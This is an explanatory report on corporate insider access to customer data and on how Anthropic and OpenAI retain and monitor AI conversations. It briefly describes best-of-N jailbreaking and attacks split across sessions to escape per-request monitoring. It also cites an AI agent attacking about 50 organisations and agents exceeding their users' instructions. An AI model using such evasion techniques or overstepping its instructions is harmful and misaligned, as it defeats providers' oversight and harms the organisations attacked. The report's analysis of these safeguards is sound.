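In November 2014, journalists reported that employees of Uber, the ride-hailing company, had a tracking tool called "God View" that displayed riders' personal information, and that an executive had suggested looking into the private lives of reporters who criticized the company. Uber, which had never claimed that its staff couldn't see customers' data, responded with a fairly specific promise about access controls. It said that a "strict policy" prohibited employees from accessing riders' and drivers' data except for legitimate business purposes, and that data security specialists were monitoring and auditing access "on an ongoing basis".

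According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Uber Technologies, Inc*, in December 2014 Uber built an automated system to monitor access, but did not design or staff it to handle thousands of employees and temporary workers. The company stopped using it in about August 2015 and began to develop another. From then until May 2016, it did not follow up promptly on alerts about possible misuse. For about the first six months of that period, it monitored access only to the accounts of prominent internal users, such as Uber executives. It checked access to other accounts only if an employee reported a colleague. The promise of ongoing monitoring stayed on Uber's website throughout.

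Until about September 2014, Uber also let every engineer and program share a single key that gave full administrative rights to its rented Amazon storage. Sharing a key makes logs much less useful, because they show what someone did with it but not who did it. In May 2014, an intruder found the key in code that an engineer had posted publicly and opened a file containing the names and licence numbers of more than 100,000 drivers. Uber discovered the breach four months later.

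The FTC announced a settlement with Uber in August 2017, then had to revise it because Uber had concealed a much larger breach. Uber had learned in November 2016 that intruders had obtained about 25.6 million names and email addresses. It paid them $100,000 and did not tell the FTC for a year, although the agency was investigating its data security at the time. Even an investigator with the power to demand records can miss an incident that a company conceals. The settlement requires outside assessments every two years for twenty years, according to Mondaq's *FTC Uber Settlement Mandates a Comprehensive Privacy Program*.

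### Ring

Ring, which Amazon owns, sold its indoor cameras as a way to protect the household, and many customers put them in bedrooms and nurseries. Its employee handbook prohibited misuse of data, but the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission v. Ring LLC* (2023) alleges that until September 2017 Ring gave every employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, access to every customer's videos. An engineer who needed outdoor footage to improve a floodlight camera could also watch people in their bedrooms. Until July 2017, staff could download the recordings without any technical restriction.

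Between June and August of that year, one employee watched thousands of recordings from the cameras of at least 81 women. He looked for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom", often for an hour or more a day. Ring's systems did not detect him. A colleague noticed and told her supervisor, who first replied that it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts. The supervisor escalated the report only after noticing that the man was watching "pretty girls". Ring then reviewed part of his activity and dismissed him.

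Ring narrowed access in stages. From September 2017, customer service agents needed a customer's consent to watch videos, but hundreds of other people did not. In January 2018, a second employee spied on a colleague through her camera. The next month, while Ring was trying to make itself more attractive to buyers, it limited engineers to videos they had a business reason to see. A contractor in Ukraine then built an unauthorised route into Ring's systems, and again the company learned of it only because an employee reported it. Most staff did not need a customer's consent to watch a private video until February 2019.

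The FTC concluded that Ring had "no idea" how often employees had misused their access before then, and thought it highly likely that many other incidents had gone unnoticed. The second point is a reasonable inference, since Ring found the known cases by luck. Amazon settled for $5.8 million, according to CBS News' *Amazon's Ring gave employees "unfettered" access to customer videos, FTC alleges*.

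### Twitter

Twitter had told users that it took measures to protect their information from unauthorised access. But in a case that became final in 2011, the FTC alleged that almost all Twitter employees had administrative control of the service, including the power to reset passwords and read private messages. The weakness became known after intruders gained that control twice in 2009. The FTC's order barred Twitter for twenty years from misleading users about security and required regular outside assessments for ten years.

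The order was in force when Saudi Arabia recruited people inside Twitter. In August 2022, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former manager of media partnerships for the Middle East, of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors also charged Ali Alzabarah, an engineer who they said had looked up thousands of accounts in 2015. He left for Saudi Arabia and has not stood trial. Neither man's job required him to see users' private information. *The New York Times* reported in 2018 that Western intelligence officials had warned the company about Alzabarah, which suggests that its monitoring had not caught him.

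Two weeks after the verdict, the press published a complaint by Peiter Zatko, whom Twitter had dismissed as head of security that January. He alleged that about half of the staff could reach live systems and users' data, and that the company kept too few logs to know what they did there. Twitter called his account inaccurate and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. The jury had ruled on Abouammo's conduct, not on whether Twitter's controls were adequate, so Zatko's description still rests largely on his own word. But he had been responsible for those controls, and his complaint closely resembled the FTC's allegations from more than a decade earlier.

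### Why the same failures recur

Staff access tends to be widest when a company is young. Giving everyone the same permissions is quick, while restricting access requires working out who needs which data and can interrupt people's work. The FTC alleged that Ring's managers ignored security when they thought it would slow growth. Ring made some of its main changes only when it wanted a buyer, and Uber made its promise about monitoring during a scandal. Customers usually can't see these restrictions, so companies have little commercial reason to impose them before something goes wrong.

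Logs help only if someone reads them and can tell misuse from ordinary work. Broad permissions make that difficult. The engineer's supervisor at Ring thought his behaviour was normal because engineers routinely opened large numbers of accounts. If Ring had allowed him to see only the footage he needed, a single attempt to open a bedroom video would have looked suspicious. At Ring and Uber, detection came to depend on employees who were willing to report their colleagues. Companies may catch other offenders through monitoring and dismiss them without a regulator hearing of it, but the Ring case shows how long an offender can continue when nobody monitors access.

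Contractors add to the problem because a company may give them as much access as employees but less supervision. Ring gave its contractors in Ukraine the same access to videos as its employees. Zoom allegedly failed to monitor its contractors, and Uber's monitoring system could not keep up with its temporary workers.

A company can also let its monitoring lapse while still promising it, as Uber did. A technical guarantee can be false from the start, as Zoom's was, but a promise about access controls can also become false later, when the company cuts a team or replaces a tool.

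Services with end-to-end encryption still need internal access controls for the data that encryption doesn't cover. In September 2025, Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, sued its owner, Meta, in federal court in California. He alleged that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data and could copy it without leaving an audit trail. The data included contact details and internet addresses but not the content of encrypted messages. Meta rejected his claims and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. His complaint is one side's account in an employment dispute, and is weaker evidence than records an investigator has compelled a company to produce.

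## Business customers' data: zero retention at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

End-to-end encryption keeps WhatsApp's staff from reading users' messages, but it can't protect a conversation with an AI model in the same way, because the model runs on the provider's server and needs readable text to produce an answer. AI developers instead offer some business customers zero data retention (ZDR), which means the provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering a request.

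Zero data retention (ZDR) is partly a technical guarantee and partly a promise about access controls. A provider that has stored nothing cannot lose old conversations to a thief, hand them to a court or find a new use for them, whatever its managers later want. But the provider's settings determine whether it stores anything, and customers can't inspect those settings, so they have to take the provider's word, as owners of Echo speakers do when Amazon promises to delete their recordings.

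The arrangement has also always had exceptions. Before June 2026, Anthropic offered it to approved business customers "except where needed to comply with law or combat misuse or harm". It also kept the results of its safety classifiers, which are programs that judge whether a request is harmful. According to Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, part of the documentation for its coding tool Claude Code, the company might also keep a flagged session for up to two years. OpenAI describes its own exception in a footnote to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). US law requires the company to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps images that may contain such material for staff to review, even for customers with ZDR.

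ZDR also covers only some features. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic keeps uploaded files on its servers until they expire or the customer deletes them, and the tool that lets a model run code keeps data for up to 30 days. Anthropic warns ZDR customers not to rely on its systems to block these features, so a programmer can use one with confidential data and lose ZDR coverage for that data without seeing an error. Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models* describes similar limits at OpenAI, where stored conversations, files and batches of requests have separate retention rules.

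### The 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Mythos 5 was available only to approved partners, while Claude Fable 5 was generally available and had extra safeguards, mainly against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Neither came with zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* announced that all prompts and outputs would be stored for 30 days on every platform that offered the models. The cloud provider stored this data for customers who used Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, but customers who dealt directly with Anthropic had to let Anthropic store it.

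In place of ZDR, Anthropic offered access controls. Its employees could read a conversation only if it had been flagged for potential serious harm, or if the customer asked in writing. Only a small group of approved reviewers could do this, using software that prevented them from exporting, copying or downloading the text. A tamper-proof log recorded every access. Anthropic would delete the data automatically after 30 days, unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep it. Eligible customers could add their own encryption keys and get logs of access to their data.

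On paper, these controls are much stronger than the ones investigators found at Ring and Uber, but they are still a promise about internal access, because Anthropic chooses the reviewers, sets the grounds for review and runs the log. There is no public evidence that a reviewer has misused this access, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if one had.

The June rule left ZDR in place for older Claude models on the same terms as before. Anthropic announced the change, which applied only to models that nobody had yet used under a promise of zero retention. Accidental retention was also unlikely, because Anthropic's server rejected any request to Fable 5 from an organisation without retention and returned an error message explaining that the organisation had to turn it on. Eufy and Zoom, by contrast, let their customers rely on a protection that did not exist.

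However, an exception for new models grows over time. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models to which the rule applies. By November 9 it listed six, after Anthropic added Fable and Mythos versions 5.1 and 5.2. The company decides which models to list. Customers can keep the old terms only by giving up Anthropic's most capable models.

### The case for keeping a record

Anthropic's main argument is that some attacks cannot be detected from any single request. Its clearest example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Suppose a model refuses such a prompt 99 times out of 100. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 300 versions has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of getting at least one answer. If Anthropic judges each request separately and then discards it, it cannot connect the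 300 attempts. If it stores the requests, it can see what looks like one person asking for the same thing 300 times.

The same applies to slower operations. A spy or an extortionist can divide an attack into steps that each resemble ordinary programming work, and spread them over several sessions and accounts. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent attacked about 50 organisations by delegating tasks to other agents and keeping stolen credentials between sessions. An agent can also do damage that its user never intended, such as breaking into a database to finish a task.

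Attackers steal credentials from vetted businesses with ZDR, and their requests then arrive under the name of a bank or a hospital, the kind of customer that might seem least likely to do any of this. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that these thefts are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. The company also needs some record of a customer's past activity to know what is normal.

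OpenAI acknowledged the problem, though it had strong commercial reasons to deny it. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could come from a researcher, but together they may indicate a planned attack.

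In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic also predicted that customers who were used to zero retention would dislike the new rule, and that its business might suffer if competitors did not do the same. Anthropic would probably not have written this if it wanted the data for commercial purposes. It also told customers that it would not train models on the data without their permission.

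The argument establishes that Anthropic needs some memory of past requests, but not necessarily that it needs the full text or has to hold the text itself. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that no system could detect behaviour over time without remembering something, and that the dispute was about how much raw content a provider needs beyond the signals it keeps. Anthropic already kept classifier results as signals under ZDR. These may not be enough to detect the attacks that worry it most, since a list of requests that all passed as harmless contains little that could reveal the pattern. The full text is more useful, but Anthropic doesn't have to keep it on its own servers.

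### The customers' objections

Microsoft raised the first prominent objection within a day. Babu (2026), in *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over data retention*, relayed a report by The Verge that the company was restricting its employees' use of the model while its lawyers examined the new terms. Microsoft was worried about customer data and confidential information. According to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*, one concern was that during an investigation Anthropic, a rival company, could read material that its safety systems had flagged.

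Microsoft's own subsidiary, the code-hosting service GitHub, was selling the model at the time. It had added Fable 5 to its programming assistant on June 9 and told business customers plainly that this model, unlike the other Claude models it offered, required data retention (GitHub, 2026). GitHub left Fable 5 off by default, and administrators acknowledged the requirement by turning it on. This was good practice, but it meant companies had to make a legal decision before their programmers could try the model.

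Many of these businesses found the decision difficult because they had made promises of their own. A business that lets a new supplier store its customers' data may have to notify every customer and rewrite contracts. Affected companies raised this repeatedly when Anthropic consulted them. They also said it mattered who reviewed the data. Rules govern who may see privileged legal documents, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports, and an approved reviewer at Anthropic is still an outsider under those rules. In *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, Lutkus (2026) warned professionals in those fields to understand the policy before processing another sensitive document with Fable 5.

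Lutkus had to update the warning twice. Anthropic withdrew both models on the evening of June 12, for reasons it attributed to the US government, and restored Fable 5 on July 1 with the retention rule still in place.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles that it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. This was reasonable even if nobody at Anthropic would have read the questions, because a private test loses its value if people suspect that a developer has a copy.

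A broader objection in the same article is that a thief can steal any stored data and a court can demand it. In 2025 a court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect its ZDR customers because it had never had their data. Access controls would not have helped these customers, since the order concerned what OpenAI had to keep rather than which employees could read it.

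### How the description of the controls changed

Over the summer, Anthropic also changed the wording about reviewers and deletion in its account of the controls, but the retention period stayed the same. By July the account had moved to a page with a new name, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

| Subject | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for human review | Conversations flagged for "potential serious harm", or a customer's written request | A "controlled access path", for example after a flag for "potential harm" |
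| Reviewers' software | Prevents export, copying and downloading | No mention |
| Data kept beyond 30 days | Data in a safety investigation, or that the law requires | Data that automated systems have flagged, or that the law requires |

The most important change is the addition of "for example". In June customers had a complete list of the reasons an employee could read their conversations, and in July they had only one example. The list may have grown, or a lawyer may have wanted room to add to it later. As with Anker's deleted promises about Eufy's cameras, the edit doesn't show whether the practice changed, and reviewers may still use the same software.

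The change to the deletion rule may have made the page more accurate. Anthropic's general policy already allowed it to keep flagged content for up to two years, as Babu reported in June. The original wording mentioned only safety investigations, which gave customers a narrower impression of what the company might keep.

The July page still linked to a technical white paper on the design of the controls. By October Anthropic had removed the link, though it continued to refer customers to its document centre for other material. The tamper-proof log, the small group of reviewers and the option of customer-managed keys all remained.

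### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On August 19, OpenAI announced that it would continue to offer zero data retention on its most capable models, and previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that would look for patterns across requests. It did not name Anthropic, but it mentioned "recent frontier-model deployments" that had required customers to let their provider retain sensitive content. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reported that *The Wall Street Journal* interpreted the preview as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers.

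Under ZDR, the customer's prompts and outputs stay on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an alternative in which it stores the content itself, encrypted with keys the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have. In both versions, OpenAI's software examines related requests together. When the software finds a risk, the customer receives a full alert and OpenAI receives only the category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff do not see the conversation. A customer who thinks the software made a mistake can choose to send OpenAI the relevant material in an appeal.

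This division suits an honest customer but makes OpenAI's enforcement harder. Its staff may have to decide whether to cut off a hospital based on a label such as "cyber, high severity", without being able to check whether the software had mislabeled a security exercise. Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case details and the provider to keep the alert. He added that the burden of investigation had moved to the customer.

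He also thought the architecture was feasible and the hard part would be verifying it. OpenAI promised a technical white paper in September, when it planned to begin the rollout. As of early December 2026, no such paper could be found publicly. Outsiders therefore have OpenAI's description of the design and statements from companies that have worked with it, but no technical account that a specialist could test for weaknesses.

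### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would change its data retention rule. iTnews' *Anthropic plans to change enterprise data retention policy* said business customers would still have to keep data for 30 days, but could store it on their own cloud infrastructure. Anthropic confirmed this on September 1, when it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) alongside Fable 5.1.

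The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* pointed out that customers still had to store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor, but had gained control over where and how they stored it. Some headlines overstated this change, including that of Willing (2026), *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, which described the company as backing away from the requirement after customers objected.

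A customer that uses all of EFS stores its prompts and outputs in its own account with a cloud provider, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses, and the customer's security team investigates. Wells Fargo, one of the banks Anthropic consulted, summarised the arrangement as "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

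Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can work without review by Anthropic's staff, but only if the customer chooses that option. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate settings, and the customer must turn on each one. A company could therefore truthfully tell its clients that it uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards while Anthropic's reviewers can still read flagged conversations. Anyone relying on that statement would also need to know which settings are on.

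The service is free, but the customer pays its cloud provider to store and move the data. The customer also needs people to deal with the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out. Some features stop working with EFS on, much as search and previews do in Dropbox's encrypted folders. Customers cannot submit new batches of requests or use Anthropic's hosted agents. If they add their own encryption key, they also lose the feature that makes the newest models answer in a fixed format.

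Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026) dates the start of the rollout to November 23. Two days later, Pogorelec reported on the public beta and wrote that Anthropic and its cloud partners keep no copy of the data after transferring it to the customer's storage. On Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud provider runs the monitoring, so conversations never leave the provider's environment. Support for Microsoft's platform was still to come.

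In its documentation, Anthropic now calls the original arrangement "Legacy ZDR" and the new one "EFS ZDR". It defines "not stored" under EFS ZDR as not stored by Anthropic. The data still exists for 30 days in the customer's account. Zoom had also given a familiar term its own meaning, but Anthropic publishes its definition where customers can read it. Even so, a manager who sees only "ZDR" in a contract could easily assume that no copy exists.

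In its documentation, under the heading "Retention regardless of arrangement", Anthropic reserves the right to keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even for customers with ZDR. This is hard to reconcile with the assurance that Anthropic keeps no copy under EFS. The clause may be left over from the older arrangement, but a careful customer would want the contract to specify whether it still applies.

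### What customer-held keys do and do not prevent

Both firms emphasise that their employees can't read the content. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* objects that this doesn't mean their systems can't. To search conversations for signs of an attack, the provider's software has to decrypt and read them, wherever they are and whoever owns the key. The same was true of Dropbox's customer-managed keys.

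A key of this sort lets the customer stop access. A bank that loses confidence in Anthropic can revoke the key or delete the stored data, and Anthropic cannot then apply a new policy to last month's conversations. Until the bank does so, it relies on the provider's software to output only what the provider has described, and the provider writes that software and can update it. A customer could gain more assurance from an independent audit or from hardware that proves which program is running (remote attestation). When the article appeared, shortly after the two announcements, neither firm had published an audit of its design or disclosed its specific criteria for treating activity as unsafe.

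The two designs also handle attacks by the customer differently. OpenAI receives a signal and can close the account. Under EFS, Anthropic says, the flags go directly to the customer, whose own staff "take it from there". This works if someone has stolen the customer's credentials or an agent has gone beyond its instructions, because the customer is then the victim and wants to know, but it works badly if the people who receive the alert are also running the attack. Anthropic can reduce that risk by choosing which organisations are eligible, and it still screens individual requests as they arrive.

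The table compares the four arrangements. The row for EFS assumes that the customer has turned on all three options.

| Arrangement | Does a copy exist? | Who can read it? | What can the customer verify? | What can the provider change alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ZDR | No, apart from flagged content, legal requirements and features that need storage | Nobody, apart from the exceptions | Very little, because deletion happens on the provider's servers | Exceptions, and which new models qualify |
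| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Yes, with Anthropic or a cloud provider | Automated systems and approved reviewers | Access logs that Anthropic supplies, if the customer is eligible | Grounds for review, choice of reviewers, length of storage |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Yes, with the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's keys | The customer's staff and OpenAI's automated systems | Where its own copy is and who holds the keys, but not what the software does with the text | Monitoring software, definition of a risk, content of the signal |
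| Anthropic's EFS | Yes, in the customer's cloud account | The customer's staff and the provider's automated systems | Its storage, keys and access logs, but not what the software does with the text | Monitoring software, definition of misuse, eligibility, list of covered models |

Customers can verify more under the two newer designs than under plain zero data retention (ZDR), even though plain ZDR leaves less data to protect. A bank can inspect its own storage account and see when someone opened it, but it can't inspect Anthropic's servers to confirm that a deleted prompt is gone. Plain ZDR is better for a customer who trusts the provider to delete its data, but one who doesn't may prefer a stored copy that it can monitor.

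### Erosion and recovery

In May 2026, a company with ZDR could use any Claude model covered by its agreement and leave no copy behind unless Anthropic flagged a conversation. To use Fable 5.2 on lasting terms, it now has to ensure that a copy exists for 30 days and let the provider's software read it. Many companies keep such logs anyway and will hardly notice. A law firm that deliberately kept none now has a new store of privileged material that a thief could steal or an opponent in court could demand. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has addressed whether a party suing the AI company could obtain logs from the customer's servers.

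Compared with June, though, the same customers have regained most of what they cared about. Those who qualify can keep Anthropic's staff from reading their conversations and hold the data themselves. Anthropic made the change mainly because customers objected. It acknowledged that many of them, especially in regulated industries, had found it difficult to use models with data retention, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* gives the same explanation. OpenAI's competing offer may have affected the timing, but it can hardly have prompted the design, because Anthropic had worked on EFS with more than 100 customers and three cloud providers, and the two announcements were only 13 days apart.

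Anthropic also restored plain ZDR for eligible customers, who can use the Fable models without any retention for their own internal business applications until EFS is ready. The company "may modify or withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse". The concession weakens Anthropic's statement in August that retention was "essential" to detect sophisticated attacks, because within weeks the company had decided that it could manage without retention for some customers for several months. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic allows only organisations that it considers low-risk, though credentials can be stolen from those organisations too.

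Customers could press for all this because Anthropic had told them about the rule before they used the models. Zoom's customers couldn't, because they didn't know that the company held the keys to their meetings. The businesses that negotiated with Anthropic were also unusually powerful, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. A small medical practice or a two-person law firm has the same duty of confidentiality but far less influence. It can apply through the request form in Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, but completing the form does not guarantee access.

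## Consumer chats: training, human reviewers and court orders

People who use a chatbot through a personal account have far less bargaining power than the banks that got Anthropic to revise its retention rule, and their terms protect them less. AI developers generally leave business customers' data out of training unless the customer agrees. By contrast, *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 28 policy documents from six large American developers and found that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, and that some offered no clear way to refuse.

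### Anthropic changes its default

Anthropic was the last of the six to adopt this default. Until September 2025, its privacy policy allowed training on consumers' chats only if they had "explicitly opted in". On August 28, 2025, Anthropic announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that it was "now giving users the choice" to let it train on their chats and coding sessions. Users already had that choice under the old policy. The update changed the default from opt-in to opt-out, as Wheeler (2025) recorded in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms.

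The change applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans. Existing users saw a pop-up window with a big black "Accept" button and, in smaller print below it, a switch that allowed training. According to *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*, the switch was set to "On" by default. After a deadline, users had to choose a setting to keep using Claude, so ignoring the window did not count as consent. The default mainly affected people who clicked "Accept" without reading further.

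Anthropic evidently extended the deadline from September 28 to October 8 and edited its announcement. Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), a law firm's note dated September 17, gives the earlier deadline. The announcement is still dated August but now gives the later one.

Users who agreed to training also agreed to let Anthropic keep their chats for five years, instead of the 30 days that apply to users who refuse. Anthropic leaves deleted chats out of future training, but deleting a chat can't remove what a model has already learned from it. Wheeler notes that when users refuse training, Anthropic may still process chats that it flags for safety review or that users report through its feedback buttons.

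Anthropic said the data would improve its models' coding and reasoning and help it detect scams and abuse. Commercial pressure may also have played a part. King and colleagues say all developers need new material because they have already scraped most of the English text on the web.

This was a withdrawal, since nobody has shown that Anthropic broke the old rule while it was in force. Anthropic was also fairly open about the change. It told users beforehand and did not apply the new terms to old conversations unless users resumed them. But someone who resumes a year-old conversation about a divorce brings it under terms that did not exist when it began.

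### Contractors reading ChatGPT conversations

Someone who allows training may not realize that people could read their conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media on September 14, 2026, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. Cox had seen instruction guides, Slack channels, the rating system and some users' prompts.

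A reviewer picks a task from a dashboard, reads the prompt, which can include a whole conversation, and summarises what the user seems to want. The reviewer then assesses several possible answers (four, according to Miranda's *Tus conversaciones con ChatGPT no son privadas*, 2026), marking at least three passages in each and explaining what is right or wrong with them. Each answer is scored from 1 (unusable) to 7 (hardly any room for improvement). The guides discourage flattery, excessive emojis and sentences in which ChatGPT pretends to have a human life, such as "as a chef, I like to...". Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) reports pay of more than $50 an hour.

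OpenAI has a good reason to pay for this work. Several lawsuits blame an overly flattering version of ChatGPT for users' suicides, and a human reader is well placed to notice when an answer flatters or condescends. OpenAI had publicly announced that it reviews chats by users who seem to be planning to hurt someone, but this project is separate from those safety reviews.

It is less clear how OpenAI selects the conversations. Its rules exclude users who have opted out of model improvement, but that could still leave a large share of ChatGPT's more than 900 million users.

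The dashboard does not show usernames, and OpenAI first runs the text through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model designed to detect and remove personal information. The company acknowledges that it can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous references, especially in short texts. Above some prompts, reviewers also saw a "user memories summary", which described what the person had used ChatGPT for and sometimes where they might live.

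Even a perfect filter for names would not protect someone who mentions a rare illness, an unusual job and a small town. King and colleagues cite interviews with contractors who reviewed chats for Meta and said they routinely saw identifiable information. The reporters who interviewed them identified at least one user from the chats. In a similar case in 2019, Bloomberg reported that Facebook, as Meta was then called, was paying contractors to transcribe users' audio chats (Fortune, 2025).

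Cox's documents revealed details that OpenAI had not advertised, such as the memory summaries. But the people who leak documents choose what a journalist sees. Cox quoted none of the prompts, to protect his sources, so readers can't judge whether the prompts were typical or how often the filter failed. The documents also describe only one project at one company, and a reviewer told Cox that the instructions kept changing. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review, but nobody has published comparable documents about its process. OpenAI may look worse than its competitors partly because someone who worked on its project talked to a journalist.

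OpenAI tells users that its service providers have "strict confidentiality and security obligations", and that it monitors and logs all access to user content. The leak also shows that these measures did not stop someone with access from letting a journalist see real users' prompts. Cox was careful with them, but a contractor with worse motives could presumably have shown them to someone else.

### Had OpenAI told its users?

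404 Media asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats. OpenAI did not answer at first but pointed to a help page after the story came out, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI has explicitly disclosed human review, although Miranda concluded that it never had. By June 3, 2026, a clause on its consumer data page allowed authorised staff and service providers to access content "to improve model performance (unless you have opted out)". King and colleagues had already found human review in OpenAI's policies in May 2025.

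OpenAI's terms therefore permitted Project Lily, but many users did not expect it. Cox saw evidence of this in some of the prompts, where users had asked ChatGPT to keep the content to itself.

OpenAI could easily have made the practice easier to notice. A curious user would most likely open OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, but that page did not mention human readers in March, June or August 2026. OpenAI's (2026) privacy policy for South Korea, dated April 1, lists hosting, customer service and safety monitoring among the jobs that outside companies do, but not rating conversations. In *Privacy Designed With Intelligence*, OpenAI promises "clear public explanations" of how it trains its models, and a clause on a separate help page hardly meets that standard.

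It is harder to tell whether OpenAI kept its promise to give service providers "the minimum amount of content" they need. Reviewers may need a memory summary to judge whether a personalised answer suits the user, but they probably don't need to know where the user lives unless the question depends on it.

European law may require more than a help page. Constantin cites *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a company's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, whether or not the eventual recipient can identify them. On that reading, OpenAI must tell users about the contractors even if it hides usernames from them.

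Opting out of training gives users partial protection. OpenAI promises not to train on their new conversations, but older ones remain available for training. If users press thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Its staff and service providers may still read chats to investigate abuse, fix problems or deal with legal matters.

### Four developers' terms

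The table compares what four developers have told consumers. The entries for OpenAI come from its help page, and those for Anthropic come from its 2025 announcement and its statement to 404 Media. The entries for Google and Meta come mainly from the policies that King and colleagues read.

| Developer | Training on consumer chats | Human review to improve models | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On by default, with an opt-out | Permitted "unless you have opted out" | December 2, 2026 |
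| Anthropic | Switch set to "On" in the pop-up, with an opt-out | Confirmed for users who have the setting on | August 28, 2025 (training); September 14, 2026 (review) |
| Google | On by default | Warns against entering "any data you would not want a reviewer to see" | May 2025 |
| Meta | On by default, with no clear opt-out | Not specified in its policies, though contractors have read chats | May 2025 |

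Google and Meta may have changed their wording on training since May 2025. King and colleagues are also inconsistent about Google, saying in one place that it offers an opt-out and in another that it doesn't offer a clear one.

Google gives the plainest warning about human reviewers, and Constantin found that its Gemini chatbot still carried a notice about them in September 2026. Google normally keeps Gemini chats for 18 months, but it keeps chats that a reviewer has read for three years, disconnected from the user's account.

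Constantin reports Anthropic's statement that it limits human review to users who "switch the setting on", but the setting was on by default in the company's August 2025 pop-up.

### The order to keep deleted chats

OpenAI promises to delete a chat within 30 days after the user clears it. As of December 2, 2026, it made exceptions for chats it had already de-identified and separated from the user's account, which could include some prepared for reviewers, and for chats it had to keep "for security or legal reasons". In 2025, for example, a court ordered it to keep nearly all chats.

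*The New York Times* and other news organisations were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They suspected that people were using ChatGPT to get around newspapers' paywalls and then deleting the evidence, but could not prove this because OpenAI was not sharing deleted logs. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", as the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) later described it. According to *OpenAI confronts user panic over court-ordered retention of ChatGPT logs*, she agreed that users seemed likely to be deleting such evidence and granted the plaintiffs' request within a day.

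The order covered deleted conversations, temporary chats and data that programmers sent through OpenAI's API, its interface for other software. The order did not affect customers with zero data retention. Almost all the people affected had no connection with the lawsuit. The Decoder's *OpenAI starts retaining all ChatGPT user data* reported that the *Times* wanted OpenAI to keep the covered material permanently.

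OpenAI appealed. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, wrote that the demand "fundamentally conflicts with the privacy commitments we have made to our users", according to Windows Report's *OpenAI is fighting back The New York Times' data preservation demand*. District Judge Sidney Stein was not persuaded. *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reports that he suggested OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to retain data for a legal process, as it was doing in this case.

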